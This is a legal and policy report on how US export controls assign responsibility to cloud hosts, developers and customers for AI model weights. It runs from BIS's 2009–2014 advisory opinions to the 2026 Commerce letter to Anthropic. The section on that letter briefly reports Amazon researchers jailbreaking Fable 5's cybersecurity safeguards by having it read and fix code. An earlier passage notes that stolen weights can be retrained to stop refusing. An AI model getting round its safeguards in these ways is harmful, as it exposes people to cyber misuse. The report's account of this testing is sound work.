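# Export controls and the liability of cloud providers that host frontier AI model weights

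## What hosts of AI models do, and how export law assigns responsibility

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who abroad may have them. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian products that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that the EAR's definition of "export" predates the modern internet and suits physical shipments. The definition fits awkwardly with AI models, which companies often keep on a host's machines. A host is a company that stores or runs other people's data and programs on its own computers, such as a cloud provider like Amazon Web Services or a data center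 operator.

Suppose a developer in California trains an advanced model, encrypts its weights (the numbers that make the model work), uploads them to a server it rents from a host in Virginia, and gives a business partner a login. Some months later, an engineer in Shanghai is running the model on his own company's machines. Alternatively, he never gets a copy, and only sends questions to the server through the partner's account and reads the answers. The host never looked at the file. China is under a US arms embargo, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict much of what may go there. Did the developer, the partner, the engineer or the host break the law in either case?

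### Why the weights matter

A neural network is a very long calculation, and its weights are numbers used in that calculation. They begin as random values. During training, computers repeatedly adjust them using a very large body of text, images or code until the output becomes useful. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone who has them, along with the model's code and enough computing power, can run the model.

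The weights are the expensive part of an AI model. The code that runs them can be short. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote a program that runs Meta's Llama 2 models in several hundred lines of C. Training a leading model takes months on tens of thousands of specialized chips, but copying the weights is quick. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and a trillion take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains a copy avoids the cost of training and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

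An engineer who has a copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run it, while an engineer who logs in to a hosted model uses the host's chips. Much of the legal dispute is about whether the law should regulate the weights, the chips or both.

### Three hosting arrangements

The simplest arrangement is renting raw machines, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The host supplies a server, electricity and a network connection, and the customer installs everything else. The customer can encrypt its weights before uploading them and keep the key, though many customers let the host's key service manage it because that is easier. Either way, the weights normally have to be unencrypted in the machine's memory while the model runs. The host could in principle read them there, unless the hardware supports confidential computing, which blocks the machine's operator from accessing data during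 processing. The host ordinarily sees who pays, which chips they rent, for how long, and how much traffic goes in and out, but it would not usually know whether a two-terabyte file is a language model or a weather archive.

On a managed platform such as Amazon's SageMaker, the customer hands its weights to software that the host operates. That software loads the model, spreads it across chips and answers requests. It cannot load weights it cannot decrypt, so the host either holds the key or has the customer's permission to use it. The host can also learn the model's size and design from the files. Contract and policy may bar its staff from opening the files, but they have the technical means to do so.

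In resale, the host offers a developer's model as a product, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. The host keeps the weights on its own systems under an agreement with the developer, and it holds the keys, perhaps with restrictions on which employees can use them. Customers receive the model's outputs but have no access to the weights. The host knows which model it is running and has a name and payment method for each customer.

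In practice, "the host" may be several companies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS split one of its approval programs for data centers in January 2025, partly because one firm may own the building, another guard it, another own the chips, another control the logins, and another use the computing power. It is hard to tell who possesses even an office document. Learn Export Compliance, a training company's site, gives the example of a spreadsheet that coworkers share online. The spreadsheet involves one firm's software, perhaps another's cloud, and the users' own data, so it is rarely clear who has it at any given moment.

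### The vocabulary of the EAR

The EAR apply to "items", which BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits to commodities, software and technology. An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or of US origin, wherever it is located. Some foreign-made products that contain US content or were made with US technology or software also count. The developer's weights are therefore subject to the EAR whether they are stored in Virginia or Shanghai. Published software and information are not subject to the EAR, so a model whose weights anyone may download is in a different legal position from a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights private.

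An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license, and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explicitly warns against confusing the two. A license is BIS's permission for an export or other regulated activity, and whether one is needed depends first on the item's classification. The Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows why the government controls the item and, when used with a chart of countries, where it can go without a license. Advanced AI chips, for instance, come under ECCN 3A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is "EAR99", and most EAR99 items can go to most countries without a license.

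Other controls depend on who will receive the item (the end user) or what they will do with it (the end use). Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* gives the example of a chip that can be exported to one country without authorization unless the end user or end use is restricted, but needs authorization for another country regardless of the buyer. Even EAR99 items can need a license if the recipient is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy.

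The EAR also define separate terms for different kinds of movement, and nearly all of them could apply to the weights in the opening case. Sending the file from California to Virginia is not an export, because it stays in the country. If the host copies it to a backup site in Frankfurt, that is a transmission out of the United States and so an export under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, unless the encryption meets the conditions of an exclusion in section 734.18. Sending it on from Frankfurt to Shanghai is a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. Giving it to a new user inside Germany, or putting it to a new use there, is a transfer (in-country). A transfer can occur without the file moving. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as counting a switch from a permitted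 to a prohibited end use as a transfer.

If an employee who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa inspects controlled technology or source code at a host's site in Virginia, BIS treats the disclosure as an export to China, even though nothing has left the building. This is called a deemed export, and the disclosure itself is called a "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, anyone who uses a password or decryption key to cause a release, even to himself, needs the same authorization as someone who exports the technology or source code.

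Weights are hard to classify under these rules. Deemed exports cover technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form that machines execute. Like object code, weights are unreadable to people, but they are not a program. The letter in an ECCN marks the kind of item, with D for software and E for technology. BIS briefly classified the most advanced closed weights as technology under ECCN 4E091, but that entry no longer exists and has not been replaced.

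These terms do not easily cover the engineer who only sends questions to the model. No copy of the weights crosses a border, and BIS has long said that using software on a remote machine, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

### Who the exporter is

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) make the exporter responsible for most of the work of classifying an item, applying for any required license and keeping records. Without a responsible party, a parcel might pass through a seller, a freight forwarder, an airline and a warehouse, with each assuming that another had checked it. Part 772 defines the exporter as the person in the United States who is a main party to the deal, usually the seller or the buyer, and has the power "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". An air courier that only carries out instructions is normally a forwarding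 agent, with lighter duties.

In the opening case, the definition points to the developer if it decided that the partner abroad should have the weights, and to the partner if the partner is an American company that passed them on by its own choice. A host that follows instructions looks more like the courier. The comparison is weaker if the host's software selected Frankfurt for a backup without anyone's instruction, because choosing where a file goes is close to what the definition describes. If the engineer stole the partner's password, then the engineer caused the release, and US authorities will struggle to reach him in Shanghai. This is a large part of why people who worry about theft look to the host.

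It is also possible that nobody broke the law. If the weights are EAR99 and the engineer works for an ordinary Chinese company, the transfer may not have needed a license. If his employer is on the Entity List, the transfer very likely needed one.

### Three ways to be liable

Exporting without a required license is the simplest violation, and BIS can impose civil penalties even on an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Applied Materials had shipped machines to the subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a license. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is the statutory maximum.

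A company can also be liable for helping someone else violate export law. The EAR forbid anyone to cause, aid, abet or permit a violation, and that language is broad enough to cover carriers, brokers and potentially hosts. FedEx, which had paid penalties over shipments it carried for others, argued in court that a carrier should not be liable for violations it did not know about. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for the government, which weakens any argument that a host is safe from liability because it resembles a courier.

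The remaining kind of liability falls on people who deal with an item after, or just before, someone else's violation. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars a person from selling, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item, among other things, with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS keeps a list of aircraft under this prohibition, and a mechanic who repairs a listed plane risks a violation even if he had no part in flying it to a forbidden place. In September 2025 BIS took eight aircraft of the Belarusian airline Belavia off the list so that they could be serviced.

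For a host, the important verb is "storing". If BIS tells a host that the copy on its Frankfurt server left the United States without a required license, the host may commit its own violation by leaving the file on its disks, regardless of who exported it. Before such a warning, the host's liability for storing the file depends on whether it knew of the violation. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

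### Where the law stands, and who disagrees about it

As of early December 2026, no classification on the Commerce Control List specifically covers model weights, because BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The same rule does apply to many hosts outside the United States because of the chips they use. Anyone who possesses these chips needs a license to use them to give companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of remote computing power.

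There are roughly four views on who should bear the duty. The oldest, which BIS set out in advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, is that the customer is the exporter and the host only supplies capacity. The second is that the duty should fall on the model's developer, who knows what the weights can do and chooses which machines hold them. The third is that hosts should screen their customers and be held responsible for ignoring warning signs. The fourth, which underlies the November rule, is that remote access to computing power should require a license, so that the host's duty depends on who uses its chips, regardless of which model they run.

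## The view that the customer is the exporter and the host is not

The oldest official answer on who exports a hosted file is an advisory opinion that BIS issued on 13 January 2009 (BIS 2009). An advisory opinion gives BIS's written view of how the rules apply to the facts a party has described. In October 2008 a company, which BIS did not name in the published letter, had asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, in which a customer's work runs across a loose group of separate machines. The company's customers reached its machines over the internet and used them to store data or to run set programs on data they supplied. The company told BIS that it had "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer".

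### The five answers of 2009

The company asked BIS whether the EAR covered the service at all. BIS said no, because a host that provides computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. That answer applies only to providing capacity. A host that sends a foreign customer unpublished software to make the service work has exported that software, and unpublished manuals or coaching in how to use the system are also subject to the EAR.

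The company next asked about section 744.6, which restricts what Americans may do even when they export nothing. Under the version then in force, Americans needed a license for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS counted hosting as such a service. A host that knew a customer was using its machines to design a nerve agent therefore needed a license, even though computing capacity is outside the EAR. BIS has since added other activities to the section, including support for the military-intelligence services of China and several other countries.

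The answer that industry cites most often is that the customer is the exporter. The exporter must be a main party to the deal, which the EAR define as someone who receives its "primary benefit, monetary or otherwise". BIS reasoned that when a user exports data it stored or produced on the host's machines, the user gets that benefit and the host does not. The host is therefore not the exporter, unless it acts as the agent of a foreign customer who is arranging the export.

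Summaries of this answer tend to omit that BIS ruled out the user as well as the host. BIS assumed that the user was abroad and wrote that such a user could not be the exporter, because the definition requires someone in the United States. Suppose a Shanghai company rents the Virginia server itself, trains a model there and downloads the weights. Neither the company, which is the main party, nor the host is the exporter, and BIS named nobody else who would have to apply for a license. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, nevertheless took BIS to mean that only the user could be the exporter.

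Their reading works for customers in the United States. *The export control implications of cloud computing* (López-Casero, 2011) gives the example of an American company that stores controlled technical data with an American host, after which someone in India downloads it. The host only provided a service, and the person in India is outside the United States. The American company did not send the data to India, but it benefited from the cloud service, and López-Casero expected the government to hold it accountable. The California developer in the opening case is in a similar position.

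The fourth question was about License Exception APP, a standing permission to export certain computers without applying for a license each time. It came with a condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computers, in person or remotely. BIS wrote that this condition still applies to an exported computer when its owner uses it to provide a service outside the EAR. But BIS did not apply the condition to a cloud that spreads work over many machines, where nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached.

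Finally, the company asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS said no, since the service is outside the EAR. A host that knows a user will be involved in missile work should consider where the user is, because the missile restriction depends on the country where the work happens, not the user's nationality.

### Whether it matters that the host could not see

BIS repeated the company's "no visibility" statement when it summarized the request, but did not rely on it in deciding who exports. Its first answer depends on whether the host sends anything to the user, and its answer about the exporter depends on who benefits, so a host that could read every file would get the same answers. On that reasoning, a managed platform that loads a customer's weights with its own software does not become an exporter just because its staff could inspect them.

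Two of the other answers do depend on what the host can see. BIS lifted the APP condition because nobody could trace users to machines, and the weapons restriction applies only to a host that knows of the weapons use. BIS closed the letter by warning that it had relied on the company's description and that different facts "may result in different regulatory obligations". Hosts that can see their customers' models can therefore cite BIS's reasoning, but they have less assurance that BIS would apply it to them.

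The benefit test is harder to apply when the host moves the file on its own initiative. BIS addressed only exports that the user makes. Braverman and Wong point out that hosts may store data overseas as part of load balancing, which spreads work across servers to use them efficiently. If a host copies the developer's weights to Frankfurt for that reason, the host chose the destination and gets much of the benefit, so BIS's test could make it the exporter. If the customer ordered and paid for a backup in Frankfurt, the test points to the customer. The encryption exclusion may make the question irrelevant for files that stay encrypted, but the 2009 opinion does not settle it for other files.

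### Foreign staff and software used online

In January 2011 BIS considered a host whose foreign employees maintained its servers in the United States and might see customers' controlled technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee is ordinarily a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) quotes BIS's main reason for excusing the host, which was that it "is not an 'exporter'" and so would not be making a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitored or screened customers' data.

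Clif Burns, the lawyer who wrote the post, objected that the rule does not work this way. Anyone who lets a foreign national see controlled technology is a deemed exporter without having exported anything in the ordinary sense, which in Burns's view is why the rule uses the word "deemed". López-Casero noted the same tension. The objection is hard to answer from the regulations, because the definition of a deemed export depends on the release of technology to a foreign person, not on who benefits from the transaction.

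BIS also did not decide who was responsible if the administrator saw controlled technology. It had excused the host, and Braverman and Wong reasoned that the administrator could not have exported the technology to himself, which would leave the customer responsible. But the customer typically does not know the nationalities of the host's staff or where the servers are. López-Casero advised customers to negotiate restrictions on access, but warned that the government would not accept any contract as shifting responsibility to the host. So the customer could be penalized for the host's staffing decisions. This risk is currently small for model weights, because unlisted technology seldom needs a license for release to a foreign employee. It would grow if BIS listed weights again.

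BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the case of the engineer who only sends questions to a hosted model. A company had asked BIS about online stores where customers use software on the seller's servers without downloading it, which Latham & Watkins equates with what is now called software as a service. The opinion describes a foreign user who sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, and it concludes that no software has been exported. The company had asked specifically about restricted encryption software and foreign government users, and BIS found no basis for requiring a license even in those cases, provided that the software stayed on a server in the United States.

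Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this view literalist, since someone running Photoshop on a distant server uses it just as he would on his own computer, apart from a slight lag. Likewise, the engineer in Shanghai can use a language model's weights, although he can't retrain them or run them after the developer closes his account. BIS added that there might still be an export of technology. If a hosted model's answer contained unpublished, controlled know-how, for example, the absence of a download would not protect whoever sent it.

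deButts (2014), in *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, read the three opinions together as an "effective safe harbor" for cloud companies. The safe harbor has limits, according to deButts. A host doesn't have to police its servers but remains responsible for what it does know, and it still has to screen the parties it deals with. Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014) similarly warned that hosts may bring a service under export rules without realizing it, through common practices that go beyond a purely cloud-based service.

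### The case for leaving the duty with the customer

People often defend BIS's position by comparing hosts to telephone companies. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating the Export Implications of Cloud Computing* uses Verizon and AT&T as examples. If an engineer in California reads a controlled formula over the phone to a colleague in Shanghai, the engineer has exported it, and nobody would expect the telephone company to have applied for a license. The company does not choose what callers say or whom they call, and it could find out what they say only by listening in.

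The comparison with a telephone company works best for a host that rents out raw machines and holds an encrypted file. It is weaker for a managed platform, whose software has to open the weights to run them. A host also stores the weights for months, whereas a telephone company does not keep the conversation. Weights are useless without the computing power a host supplies, but a formula read over the phone is useful without the phone line. Carriers are not exempt from export law either, as FedEx's 2022 court loss shows.

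The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, applied this argument to AI most fully in January 2024. BIS had asked for comments on how to deal with customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models. SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) cited all three opinions and argued that any duty to report on a model should fall on the customer. SIIA wrote that IaaS providers have no access to their customers' workloads and that customers encrypt their content. It added that customers treat the type and volume of their training data as trade secrets and have legitimate reasons not to share them with a host. SIIA therefore expected that making hosts describe their customers' models would produce no useful information and would push customers toward foreign hosts.

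In 2009, BIS excused the host because the user benefits from the export, whereas SIIA wanted to excuse it because the host cannot see what it is hosting. SIIA's reason is easier to defend as policy, since it makes little sense to ask a company for facts it does not have. But it covers fewer hosts, because it does not excuse a company that resells a developer's model and knows which model it is running, or a managed platform that holds the keys. SIIA's statement about encryption is also too broad for rented machines without confidential computing, where the host could read the weights in memory.

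The customer knows best what is in the file, but it often knows less about where the file is. López-Casero wrote in 2011 that many hosts could not or would not say where they kept customers' data. Large hosts now let customers choose a region, which weakens that objection, but the host still hires the administrators and decides how its systems copy files. If the law puts the whole duty on the customer, compliance depends on the host telling the customer the truth about these things.

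The best reason not to call hosts exporters is probably that exporters are liable even for violations they did not know about. If storing a customer's file made the host its exporter, the host would be responsible for the classification and destination of every file it stores, including files it cannot open. Its only safe response would be to inspect every file or refuse customers who encrypt. This argument does not apply to a narrower duty that covers only hosts that know of a violation.

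Companies have also relied on the opinions for years. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024) reports that when BIS considered restrictions on cloud access, the software trade group BSA and the National Foreign Trade Council objected that new controls would contradict the 2009 and 2011 opinions. The council urged BIS to keep to "longstanding precedent". Microsoft opposed broad controls on Chinese customers but suggested that the government could make hosts check who their customers are.

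Hosts can also cite a privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, which bars them from disclosing customers' communications or records without legal process unless an exception applies. In April 2024, commenting on a proposal to make hosts collect and report information about foreign customers, SIIA (2024) argued that the act protects even names, addresses and payment details. This is a serious objection to routine reports to the government, but a much weaker one to a duty to refuse service, because a host can check its own records and close an account without disclosing anything.

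### Objections to relying on the opinions

BIS tied each advisory opinion to the facts it had been given, and these opinions are not regulations. López-Casero stressed that the 2009 opinion covers a limited scenario and that lawyers have to judge every other arrangement separately. A host that resells a frontier model has a very different business from the one described in the 2008 request.

Industry replies that BIS itself has treated the reasoning as general. BIS extended its 2009 conclusion to foreign staff in 2011 and to online software, which the original letter had not mentioned, in 2014. It also selects opinions for publication because it considers them of general interest. These are good reasons to think BIS would find it awkward to penalize a host for conduct that fits the opinions' logic, but BIS could still change its mind.

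The age of the 2009 reasoning is a more substantial objection, but mainly for chips. In 2009 a host mostly held other people's data, and the worry was that the data would leave the country. BIS had not yet restricted AI chips, so it had no reason to ask whether a Chinese company could benefit from hardware it was not allowed to buy by renting computing power. Now that is one of BIS's main concerns. The 2009 reasoning holds up better for weights, since a host that stores a model is doing much the same thing as one that stored technical drawings.

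Defenders can reply that if renting out computing power has become dangerous, Congress or BIS should change the law openly instead of stretching the word "export". BIS seems to have partly agreed. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but the bill has not become law. The fourth answer of 2009 also shows that BIS had another option all along, which was to permit the export of a machine on condition that certain people never used it, even remotely.

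Sanctions law is another difficulty, because a service that BIS does not control may still be illegal. BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) might require a license to serve certain places or people. It gave no such warning in 2014, and Burns complained that readers might think they could lawfully offer hosted software to users in Iran, which would break OFAC's rules on services. The United States has no general ban on providing services to China, so sanctions affect the engineer in Shanghai only if he or his employer is subject to them. But because of sanctions, hosts already have to check some customers' names and locations, which makes it harder to argue that any screening is impractical.

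### What remains of the opinions

BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included all three opinions on 30 May 2026. The November 2026 rule departed from them for large amounts of computing power rented to companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips, not a reversal. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to the 2009 guidance. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

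The rule applies to chips that have left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that chips in an American data center have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover computing power rented there. A host therefore needs a license if a Chinese company rents enough advanced chips in Frankfurt, but it can still rely on the 2009 opinion if the company rents the same chips in Virginia.

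## The view that the model's developer should carry the duty

The argument for putting the duty on the developer is that it knows what the model can do and decides who gets it. The 2009 BIS opinion put the duty on the host's customer because the customer benefits when a file leaves the country. A developer that rents servers is the host's customer, so it often carries the duty under that opinion too. The two approaches give different results when the developer and the host's customer are separate companies. If a bank in New York uses Claude through Amazon, the bank is Amazon's customer, but Anthropic made the model and sets the terms for using it.

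A developer decides how much computing power to spend on a model before training starts, tests the finished model, and can find out what it does without its safeguards. A host that holds an encrypted file can do none of this. A developer also has few people to keep track of. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the most advanced closed weights as closely held, usable only by the developer, companies that negotiate for access, and thieves. A regulator can also watch a handful of developers more easily than every data center that might hold a two-terabyte file.

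The US government has acted on this view twice. In January 2025 it created a license requirement for weights, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners two of its models.

### The license requirement for weights

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was mainly about chips, but it also added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The new entry covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, counting any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to reach that total.

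BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability because models generally improve with it, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones. The threshold suited a duty on developers because they set a "compute budget" in advance and so know how much compute a model used, which a host would struggle to work out from the weights.

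Sending such weights to any foreign country needed a license. BIS would presume against granting one unless the destination was among 18 allies, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. BIS reasoned that after even one leak, whoever gets a copy keeps the model's abilities for good and can pass them on.

An exception called AIA let companies based in the United States or the allied countries receive weights without a license if the exporter made sure they had certain security measures in place. An American developer could have sent its weights to an American company's data center in Brazil, but it would have needed a license to give them to a Brazilian company, even at that company's office in Germany. BIS also exempted the employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export rule for weights, so a Chinese engineer at a California lab could keep working with the lab's weights.

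If the rule had covered only weights produced in the United States, developers could have avoided it by training elsewhere. BIS therefore extended the EAR to weights produced abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large enough model on Nvidia hardware would have needed a US license to send the weights to Singapore, and compressing or retraining the model on other machines would not have changed that.

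A developer needed a license to send weights privately to a partner in Brazil but could still publish them for anyone without one. BIS knew of no open model trained with 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The control would therefore have narrowed as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would be exempt, and anyone could add a quarter as much training, or 10^26 operations, to an open model without bringing the result under control.

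BIS did not restrict access, so people abroad could keep using even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a hosted model. BIS considered this an advantage of controlling where weights are stored.

### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS would tell enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime.

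The rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it, although many commentators assumed it was already gone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached this conclusion in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to examine the announcement. Commerce had told GAO that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. For about 18 months, a developer that sent frontier weights to a Brazilian company without a license would have broken a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge the risk for themselves.

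BIS ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, it removed ECCN 4E091, the rule on models trained abroad and the AIA exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. Because BIS never enforced the 2025 rule, there is no evidence on whether licensing weights would have worked or how developers would have coped.

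### What still restricts an export of weights

Unpublished American weights are subject to the EAR. Without their own entry on the Commerce Control List, they are probably EAR99, unless a technology entry written for something else covers them. A developer can therefore send them to most buyers in most countries, including many buyers in China, without a license.

The exceptions mostly depend on the recipient. Under part 744 of the EAR, a developer generally needs a license to send weights to a company on the Entity List. It also needs one if it knows that the weights will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, or will go to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. Under the embargoes in part 746, almost anything sent to Cuba or North Korea needs a license. Treasury sanctions have a similar effect for Iran.

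Chip licenses can also restrict transfers of model weights. In January 2026, BIS revised the terms on which it would license sales of certain AI chips to China and Macau. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, if the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer weights trained on those chips to an end user not disclosed in the license, or transfer them without BIS's authorization.

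These controls depend on who the buyer is and what it plans to do. A host that has the buyer's name, payment method and login records may know as much about that as the developer does. The developer knows more about the model's training and abilities, but the amount of training no longer matters, and the model's abilities matter only if the developer knows of a forbidden use.

BIS can also notify a single company that it needs a license for particular exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that these letters avoid the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation, and that BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026, Commerce sent one to an AI developer.

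### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with blocks on cybersecurity tasks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way around the blocks (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised his concerns with senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

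On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, reports that Lutnick required a license to export the Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted.

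The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS notify someone that an export needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

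Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said instead that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein called the facts murky.

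On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a second letter that lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. The government dropped the controls on 30 June, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 working again on Amazon's platform the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter after talks with the government, and according to Classmethod, the filter blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time.

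The developer supplied the remedy, which supports placing the duty on the developer. But a host made the discovery, even though Anthropic, the US government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release. A company that resells a model can study it as any user can, and a large one has the staff to do it well.

### What happened on the cloud platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Anthropic's models through its Bedrock platform. About four hours after the letter arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the directive. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, reproduces the notice, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same news. Microsoft's platforms also dropped the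 models, according to The State of AI, though it gives few details.

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, and AWS said it acted at Anthropic's request. Neither the press coverage nor the legal commentary mentions a similar letter to Amazon, Microsoft or any other host. A host may still have received one, because these letters are normally confidential and the public learned of this one only because Anthropic announced it.

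AWS would still have taken a risk by refusing. The license requirement applied to Anthropic, but anyone who knowingly helps another company violate the EAR can be liable too, and after that evening AWS could hardly have claimed not to know. Its best defense would have been that using a hosted model is not an export.

The episode is good evidence that a duty on the developer can reach hosts without naming them. A single letter to Anthropic took two models off Amazon's platform worldwide within hours. This worked because AWS knew it had the models and was reselling them under an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could not have withdrawn a copy on a customer's own machines.

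Anthropic has since made more use of this kind of control. For Fable 5 that June, AWS showed Bedrock customers how to change a setting so that the platform shared their data with Anthropic, which wanted to keep it for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1 in September, it said Anthropic classed the model as a Covered Model, which carries extra rules on data retention, safety review and access, whichever company offers it.

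A developer responsible for misuse has to see what users do, but on a resale platform it sees only what the host passes on. This conflicts with the reason many companies choose a cloud platform, which is to keep their data within it. AWS and Anthropic have announced an arrangement that lets eligible customers use Covered Models while storing the data in cloud space they control, so the conflict may be manageable.

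### Whether access to a model is an export

Mayer Brown mainly objects that Commerce had not previously treated remote access as an export. BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 weigh against treating it as one. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS the power the letter relied on. The firm adds that Commerce had never treated a whole model as controlled technology, since ECCN 4E091 covered only weights.

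Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view through the deemed export rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or code.

According to the essay, the government will probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, and the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility doesn't make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make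 every answer one.

Mayer Brown also objects that the letter does not fit the definition of technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the firm notes that the EAR's word is "required". Lutnick did not say which item Anthropic's models are required for. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's output might be information necessary for cyberattack tools that the EAR control. That could justify requiring a license for dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay points out that the letter was about the models and did not mention individual outputs.

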